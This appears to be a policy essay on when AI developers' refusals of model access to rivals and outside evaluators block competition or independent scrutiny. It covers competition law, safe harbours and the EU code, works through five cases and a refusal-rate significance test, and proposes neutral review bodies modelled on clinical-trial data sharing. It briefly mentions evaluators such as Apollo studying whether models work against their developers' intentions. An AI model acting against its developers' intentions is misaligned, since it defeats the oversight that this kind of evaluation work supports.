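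The Commission has gone furthest in a case about access to users. Meta shut other companies' AI assistants out of WhatsApp, then offered to let them back in for a fee. On 9 June 2026 the Commission ordered Meta to restore access while the investigation continued (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). Teresa Ribera, the Commission's competition chief, said rivals couldn't have sustained the fee. The order can last until June 2029, and Meta risks a fine of up to 10% of its annual revenue if it disobeys. Meta said it would appeal and complained that OpenAI and other very large companies would now use a paid service for free.

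In its full decision, the Commission rejected Meta's arguments that rivals didn't need WhatsApp and that technical pressures justified excluding them, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*. The second rejection is relevant to developers who cite a shortage of computing power to justify refusing access. But the order is provisional and is based on WhatsApp's very large number of European users. A company that sells only a model, and whose customers can easily buy another, doesn't have that kind of market power. The decision is a more direct warning to companies such as Google, which makes both models and the phone software people use to reach them.

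### Whether any law protects the researcher

Competition law does little for a researcher who loses access, because researchers seldom compete with the developer. A plaintiff seeking damages under American antitrust law must show an injury that flows from reduced competition, and an abandoned study usually isn't one. Even a customer's injury can be too indirect. In *Trinko*, three justices would have dismissed a law firm's suit because its loss merely followed from that of AT&T, its phone company. An evaluator that sells a monitoring tool in competition with the developer's own might have a claim as a business.

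A small developer with 5% of the market could almost certainly ban every university that has criticised it without breaking competition law, because it has no market power. A dominant developer might sell to all its rivals on equal terms but close the account of anyone who studies whether its model deceives users. Its rivals could compete as before and would have no grounds for complaint, but users would lose the research. A regulator enforcing competition law could even make that developer supply a rival that does no safety research.

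*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* proposed in 2024 that developers fill this gap with two voluntary promises. A legal safe harbour would protect good-faith, public-interest research from lawsuits if the researcher followed established practice for disclosing security flaws. A technical safe harbour would prevent developers from closing researchers' accounts for the same work. The paper's most important condition was that companies shouldn't decide what counts as good faith "at the sole discretion" of their own staff, as the policies of Meta and Anthropic then allowed.

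Developers have adopted more of the legal promise than the technical one. OpenAI extended its protection for security researchers to some academic work on model safety around the time of the proposal. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay people for finding security flaws, published a standard safe harbour for AI research that companies can adopt. But no large developer appears to have promised all good-faith researchers that it won't close their accounts. Anthropic and OpenAI have instead expanded access for evaluators they choose.

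American public law similarly makes prosecution less likely for some researchers but doesn't guarantee them an account. Since 2022 the Justice Department's policy has been not to prosecute good-faith security research under the main federal law against hacking. In 2024 the US Copyright Office advised against an exemption for people who bypass AI safeguards to test for bias and other faults. It thought their difficulties came mostly from the companies' terms and account closures, which copyright law doesn't govern.

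The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to creating a duty of access. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to give enough independent evaluators free access to their riskiest models after release, including any chain of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories must publish the criteria by which they choose evaluators. They also promise not to retaliate against evaluators, legally or technically, for testing the model or publishing their findings, as long as the evaluators follow certain rules. A signatory normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days.

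These promises cover much of the 2024 proposal, but only for evaluators the developer selects. The code lets the developer write the selection criteria and doesn't stop it from excluding rivals or groups that train their own models. It also exempts any model the developer can show is as safe as one it has already assessed. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025. The university group from the first section could apply to a signatory and would know the criteria, but the code would give it no right to appeal a rejection.

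The EU's AI Act gives the Commission stronger powers than any researcher has. The Commission can demand access to a general-purpose model, through the API or the source code, to evaluate it for compliance or systemic risk, and it can appoint independent experts to do the work. If it appointed a group that the developer had refused, that group could still test the model, but the Commission would decide what to investigate.

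## How to judge whether an exclusion blocks competition or scrutiny

Since the law seldom settles whether an exclusion blocks scrutiny, other people usually have to judge, such as the developer's own staff, the applicant, an auditor or a journalist. They can ask six questions, in this order:

1. What harm does the developer fear?
2. Does the rule target an act or an identity?
3. Would a narrower condition prevent the harm?
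4. Does the developer treat favourable and critical applicants with the same ties alike?
5. Can the people affected see the restriction and the reason for it?
6. Can another competent, independent party do the excluded work and publish the results?

The order matters because the developer has to say what harm it fears before anyone can judge whether a condition would prevent it. The answers help to judge both the developer's motive and the effect on outsiders, and one doesn't determine the other. A developer that honestly fears copying may shut out the only people able to check one of its claims. Another may refuse a critic out of spite but do little damage because five other groups can run the same test.

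### Naming the harm and fitting the rule to it

Before deciding whether to exclude an applicant, the developer should write down the harm it expects from granting access, specifically enough that someone could dispute it. "The applicant could train the coding model it sells on 50,000 of our answers" is better than a vague phrase like "competitive risk", because an outsider can check whether the applicant sells a coding model and how many answers it asked for. If the only harm the developer can name is embarrassment, the developer is avoiding scrutiny.

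Few developers will admit to excluding someone to block competition or scrutiny, and one that wants to avoid criticism can easily say it fears copying. Citing a plausible harm is therefore little evidence of the developer's motive. A change in its stated reason after people complain is stronger evidence, though the developer may only be explaining itself better.

A rival could obey a ban on training models with Claude's answers and still run safety tests, whereas a ban on OpenAI's employees excludes them regardless of what they do. But a developer can't always observe the act it fears. For example, it can't see whether an engineer remembers a training method from its internal records, so rules about who may read those records have to depend partly on who the reader works for.

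Rules that ban certain acts can also block scrutiny, because some acts are typical of testers. DeWitt clauses banned publishing benchmark results, which reviewers do far more often than copiers. Anyone judging a rule should ask whether it would mostly stop reviewers or copiers.

Developers already use conditions narrower than exclusion for work that could be very dangerous. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes generally available models that block most hacking work and three tiers of access with fewer blocks, which vetted security professionals can apply for. A developer that can vet people for hacking tools needs a reason for not vetting AI researchers. It may have a good one, because an honest description of a security firm's work removes most of the worry about giving it access, while a rival's honest description would confirm that it wants to use the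 model to compete.

If a condition that is easy to impose would prevent the harm the developer named, and it still refuses access, that harm is probably not its only reason. But the developer may lack the staff to check that people follow the condition.

### Equal treatment, openness and substitutes

The most direct sign that a developer is avoiding scrutiny is that it admits friendly applicants but refuses critics with the same ties. The comparison is fair only if both asked for the same kind of access, since giving out training records is riskier than giving out API credits.

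Anthropic gave METR employee-like access even though METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* had faulted the company's argument, which counts in Anthropic's favour. However, METR is prominent and refusing it would have attracted attention, so its experience is a poor guide to how Anthropic would treat a little-known critic.

Equal treatment may also mean that critics have already softened their reports. Bak-Coleman objects that AEF-1 can't deal with an evaluator who writes a favourable report in the hope of another invitation. If every evaluator did that, the developer would have no critics to refuse. The AI Evaluator Forum letter asks companies not to retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and calls for funding arrangements that assure evaluators they won't lose their money for reaching them.

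People who lose access should know that a restriction applies to them, which rule it comes from and how to appeal. Without this information, they can't propose a narrower condition or compare their treatment with anyone else's. A developer can have good reason to hide how its classifier works, but it can still tell a customer, "We think you are training a model on our answers." A rule can be public and still be unfair, as with the ban on publishing benchmarks that Oracle included in its licence.

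The question about substitutes is the best guide to how an exclusion affects the public. A substitute needs the skill to do the work, independence from the developer, enough access and the right to publish. Mowshowitz quotes Apollo Research's terms for its OpenAI pilot, which let OpenAI ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but "not simply because a finding is unfavorable". Apollo can also tell readers when OpenAI has declined to confirm something OpenAI employees said. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits essential to the agreement.

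An evaluator with good terms may still not replace an excluded group, because the two may be studying different questions. Apollo's six people at OpenAI are investigating whether models work against their developers' intentions, so they can't replace a group that wanted to know whether ChatGPT gives teenagers dangerous dieting advice. In its letter, the Forum asks developers to admit several organisations with different expertise, and says that embedded evaluators should complement broader access for independent researchers, not replace it.

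If nobody else can do the excluded applicant's work, the exclusion blocks scrutiny, whatever the developer intended. The developer should then look for a way to give somebody access, even if its fear of rivals is real. If another group can do the work and publish it, a genuine commercial reason usually justifies refusing a particular applicant.

### Five cases

The answers for the university group and the rival's employee are partly conditional, because both cases are hypothetical.

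| Case | Harm feared | Act or identity | Narrower condition | Equal treatment of critics | Visible and reasoned | Substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's safety comparisons | Claude helps a rival build its products | Identity, after a forbidden act | An account only for testing | No close comparison known | Yes | Others can test Claude, but only OpenAI can change GPT |
| Windsurf | Claude reaches OpenAI; computing power runs short | Identity of an expected owner | Supply until the sale, with limits on data | No sign that criticism mattered | Yes, at short notice | No testing to replace |
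| Hidden Fable 5 limits | Others build frontier models faster | Act | A visible limit or vetted access | Yes, among ordinary users | Announced in general, hidden in use | Only evaluators whom Anthropic invites |
| University group training open models | Answers become training data | Act | Agreed tests and no training on the answers | Compare with other groups that train models | Depends on the developer's reply | Only if another group has the access and the interest |
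| Safety researcher employed by a rival | Secrets reach the employer | Identity | Public models only | Compare with friendlier researchers who have similar ties | Depends on the developer's reply | Usually |

Anthropic's best defense for excluding OpenAI is that OpenAI's engineers had broken Anthropic's terms, that Anthropic can't tell from an API request what an engineer will do with the reply, and that it had promised to keep safety testing open. This defense is persuasive if OpenAI soon had a working account for tests. Neither company appears to have published the date or terms of any such access. Without them, the best judgment is that Anthropic was protecting itself from a competitor and also blocked some useful safety work for as long as OpenAI had to wait.

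Anthropic can defend cutting Windsurf's access by saying that computing power was scarce and that it preferred to save it for customers who would stay. That defense would be more convincing if Anthropic had also cut access for other customers who seemed likely to leave. But Windsurf was selling a coding tool, not testing Claude's safety, and outside testers could still buy access directly from Anthropic. The decision may therefore have been hard on Windsurf's users without reducing scrutiny of Claude.

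The hidden Fable 5 limits probably did more damage to scrutiny than either of Anthropic's cutoffs, because outside testers couldn't tell whether they were measuring the model or the limit. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports critics' fears that academics would be unable to benchmark the model or do AI research in the public interest. The limits still seem to do well on two of the questions, since they targeted an act and nothing Anthropic published suggests that its classifier checked whether a user had criticised the company.

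Anthropic's best answer is that a hidden limit could be narrower and so affect fewer innocent people, that it had announced the limit in the system card, and that invited evaluators could test other versions. But an uninvited tester still had no help from these measures in interpreting a low score.

Anthropic's account of the harm also changed. At launch it wrote about rivals who break its terms and models that speed up their own development. A day later, according to Silicon Canals, it said the purpose was to stop foreign adversaries from using Fable 5 to train competing frontier models faster. It also narrowed the scope to frontier-scale data pipelines and low-level code for certain non-standard chips. If Anthropic had published that scope at launch, the university group would have known that the limit probably didn't cover its small models. If foreign adversaries were the main worry, Anthropic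 could have exempted researchers whose identity and employer it had checked.

Anthropic fixed the worst problem by making the limit visible. It also gave users ways to report mistakes, including an appeal form for API requests (Hacker News, *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*). But researchers still need an exemption or a substitute if the limit blocks their project.

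A developer that refuses the university group can argue that it can't see what happens to saved answers, that a thousand well-chosen answers can improve a model, and that anyone could download the improved model. These are good reasons to withhold the model's full reasoning and forbid training on its answers, but weak reasons to stop the group from asking a public model about hacking, especially since a copier could buy the same answers under another name. Anthropic has discussed evaluation with Hugging Face, which also trains some open models. If Anthropic refused the university group for training open models, it would need to explain why it treated the two differently.

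The best reason to exclude a rival's safety researcher is that they can't unlearn what they read, and their employer decides what they work on next. A developer can therefore reasonably keep its training methods from them, but it has little reason to stop them from testing a public model on the terms that OpenAI and Anthropic gave each other in 2025.

Making exceptions for friendlier applicants would weaken a developer's case for excluding others. OpenAI chose Goodfire as an assessor after Anthropic had invested in it. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion, and notes that Goodfire's assessments are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. An investment differs from a job because an investor may have no say in a company's daily work. But if OpenAI admitted Goodfire and then refused a critical evaluator in which Anthropic held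 a similar stake, the tie to Anthropic alone couldn't explain the refusal.

### Testing refusal rates

Comparing two applicants rarely proves unequal treatment, because they will differ in other ways. With more applicants, an outsider can compare refusal rates. For example, if forty people with similar commercial ties apply to a developer's research programme and half of them have previously criticised it, the outsider can check whether the developer refuses the critics more often.

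| Applicants | Refused | Admitted | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 who had criticised the developer | 12 | 8 | 60% |
| 20 who had not | 5 | 15 | 25% |

The gap looks large, but chance could have produced it. Fisher's exact test measures how easily. Imagine writing the 40 names on cards, shuffling them and refusing the first 17. On average, 8.5 of those 17 cards would name critics. The probability of getting exactly 12 critics is:

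$$P(12)=\frac{\binom{20}{12}\binom{20}{5}}{\binom{40}{17}}\approx 0.022$$

The numerator is the number of ways to pick 12 of the 20 critics and 5 of the 20 others, and the denominator is the number of ways to pick any 17 of the 40 applicants. Adding the probabilities of more extreme results, with 13 to 17 critics, gives a total of about 0.027. A two-sided test also includes results equally lopsided in the critics' favour, which gives a *p* of about 0.054.

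If criticism made no difference, shuffling would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about once in 19 tries (*p* = 0.054). Researchers often treat a *p* below 0.05 as significant, so this result just misses. That doesn't show that the developer was fair. It also doesn't mean there is a 5.4% chance that the developer was fair, because the test assumes that criticism played no part.

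A single decision can change whether *p* falls below 0.05. If the developer had refused one more critic, *p* would have been about 0.025, and if it had refused one fewer, about 0.11. Even if a developer's true refusal rates were 60% for critics and 25% for others, a programme of this size would produce a *p* below 0.05 only about half the time. With twice as many applicants and the same observed refusal rates, *p* would be about 0.003.

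Many access programmes are much smaller. OpenAI's 2026 pilot, for example, has four outside assessors. If it had also refused four applicants, *p* would fall below 0.05 only if all four refused applicants were critics and none of the four assessors was. Investigators could combine data from several years or developers, as long as they compared critics with others within each programme before adding up the results. Otherwise, a strict programme that happened to attract many critics could make the programmes look biased against critics when combined.

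A small *p* wouldn't prove a bad motive either. Suppose this developer refused everyone who asked for internal records and admitted everyone who asked for API credits. If 12 critics and 5 others had asked for internal records, the developer would have produced the figures in the table without considering anyone's opinions. Comparing only applicants who asked for the same access avoids this problem, but it leaves fewer people in each comparison, which makes a bad motive even harder to prove.

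The investigator must also decide who counts as a critic before seeing the developer's decisions. Otherwise, the investigator may remember a harsh blog post by a refused applicant and overlook a similar one by an admitted applicant. Critics who expect a refusal may never apply, so they won't appear in the figures.

Even without statistical proof, a gap between 60% and 25% is a good reason for an investigator to read the developer's explanations for all 17 refusals. If the developer refused critics over ties that it accepted in other people, its files will be better evidence than the *p*-value.

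### What records to keep

For this comparison, a developer would need to record what access each applicant wanted, the ties they declared, the decision, the specific ground for any refusal and any narrower condition it offered. It should also record every exception, such as an applicant it admitted despite working for a rival. Someone outside the company could add whether the applicant had previously criticised the developer, so that the developer doesn't compile a list of its critics.

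No large AI developer appears to publish records of the evaluators it refuses. Developers announce some of the evaluators they admit, but not who else applied. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for dispute resolution, conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, and a record of refusals would fit naturally among them. Anthropic acknowledged in September 2026 that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

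Medical research has a useful model. Drug companies hold detailed clinical trial data that outside scientists want to re-analyse, but they worry about competitors and patients' privacy. Vivli's *Reasons for Denial of Data Requests* lists refusals on its data-sharing platform by ground, with the data holder, proposal title and request number for each. By February 2025, it had eight entries, covering seven proposals, under "potential conflict of interest, and a potential competitive risk". In one, AbbVie refused a request to use its data to confirm an earlier analysis of patients on adalimumab, a drug it makes. AbbVie may have had a good reason, but the entry shows that a refusal on competitive grounds can also stop someone from checking a result.

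The request numbers let readers compare how different organisations answered the same proposal. One proposal was to check whether trial data were available and then re-analyse them. Regeneron said the proposal lacked clear scientific merit, while Daiichi Sankyo cited ongoing regulatory activities. Pfizer said it had no legal authority to share four of the studies, and Bristol Myers Squibb considered another four outside its policy. These answers could all be honest, since each organisation held different data. If a university group asked Anthropic, Google and OpenAI for the same access, a shared register would let readers compare their answers.

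Vivli's list also shows how a vague reason can hide a refusal to be checked. Of the 14 proposals listed as lacking clear scientific merit, four were to re-analyse trials or check their integrity. The reviewers may have been right about all four, but readers can't tell from that phrase. An AI developer should therefore publish a sentence or two of explanation with each category.

The list omits approvals and the applicants' ties, so nobody could use it alone to run the test above. A register for AI access would need to include both.

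A count of refusals would also need to include applicants who dropped out. Applied Clinical Trials reports a study of trial-data platforms in which review panels rejected only 6.8% of the proposals that reached them. But of 234 proposals submitted, only 177 were processed and met the initial requirements, and 113 ended in a data-sharing agreement. Some of the others may still have been pending. A developer could likewise report a very low refusal rate if it discouraged critics with paperwork instead of formally refusing them.

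The developer could keep the full records, let an auditor inspect them, and publish totals that don't identify applicants. The auditor would need to check the underlying files, because a developer could hide a pattern by mislabeling its reasons. The AI Evaluator Forum has the expertise to hold a register, but its members apply for this kind of access themselves and might see their rivals' plans, so a university or public agency would be a better choice.

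A university library could collect applications and replies from anyone willing to share them, without waiting for developers to agree. The collection could show that a developer had given different answers to two applicants with the same tie. It couldn't establish refusal rates, because people are more likely to send in a refusal than an approval.

### Giving the decision to a neutral body

Keeping records lets outsiders find unfair decisions afterwards, but a neutral body could prevent some of them. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* proposed that applicants be reviewed in advance by universities or the National AI Research Resource, an American programme that gives researchers computing power and other tools. It argued that this would widen access without taking up developers' staff time, and that the reviewers wouldn't share the companies' incentives. Developers would keep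 some control over access, and suspended researchers could appeal.

The Yale University Open Data Access (YODA) Project has gone further with clinical trials. It began in 2011 with the device maker Medtronic, which was under pressure to disclose more safety information, according to Applied Clinical Trials. Ross's *Overview and experience of the YODA Project* says the project commissioned two independent analyses of all the trials of a Medtronic bone-growth product, then made the data available to other scientists. Johnson & Johnson joined in 2014. According to the company's *Yale Open Data Access Project*, YODA's reviewers decide whether to provide access to its data and have approved most requests.

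*Yale University Open Data Access (YODA)* describes how the project handles data requests. The lead researcher and key colleagues complete a conflict-of-interest form, and YODA's staff consider the proposal's scientific merit. If they can't tell whether it has any, they consult outside experts with no affiliation to the company or to YODA. The company may point out that someone is already doing similar research, but that can't block the request. YODA publishes the proposal, a summary of the company's comments, any outside reviews and the decision. Most approved researchers work on a secure platform from which they can't copy the data.

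Other drug companies, including GlaxoSmithKline and Roche, set up independent boards to review requests. Applied Clinical Trials reports that one board considered both whether applicants had conflicts of interest and how they managed them. An AI developer could easily do the same. If a university group managed a student's conflict by keeping the student away from confidential material, its board could admit the rest of the group.

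An AI version could work similarly. The developer would list the harms it fears and the information it wants to protect, and the neutral body would assess applicants against that list. The developer could object only on a listed ground and with evidence, and the body would publish the objection with any technical secrets removed. This would prevent the developer from refusing a critic by citing a new kind of conflict after the critic had applied.

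Decisions about access to AI models need to be faster than decisions about trial data, because a model may be out of date within months, while a finished trial doesn't change. YODA aims to decide on requests within 30 days and may take another 30 to provide the data. Outside testers sometimes have only a week with an unreleased model, so a neutral body would have to approve organisations in advance and decide quickly on each test.

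YODA's rules would also exclude some useful AI testers. YODA rejects commercial projects, so it would probably turn away a company that wanted to test a model to improve a monitoring product. It also requires applicants to belong to an institution that can oversee research, which could exclude a skilled amateur who finds jailbreaks at home. An AI body would need to consider what access these people wanted, because a public model's answers need much less protection than its training records.

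A developer would still have influence over a neutral body. When a researcher asks YODA for data that the company hasn't yet prepared for sharing, the company first decides whether it can legally and practically provide the data. An AI developer could similarly say that a model wasn't ready for outsiders, and a reviewer at a university would struggle to disagree. The reviewers would also need funding. Stanciuc reports that Anthropic has said it would prefer pooled or government money for its evaluators, and the case for that is at least as strong for the reviewers who choose the evaluators.
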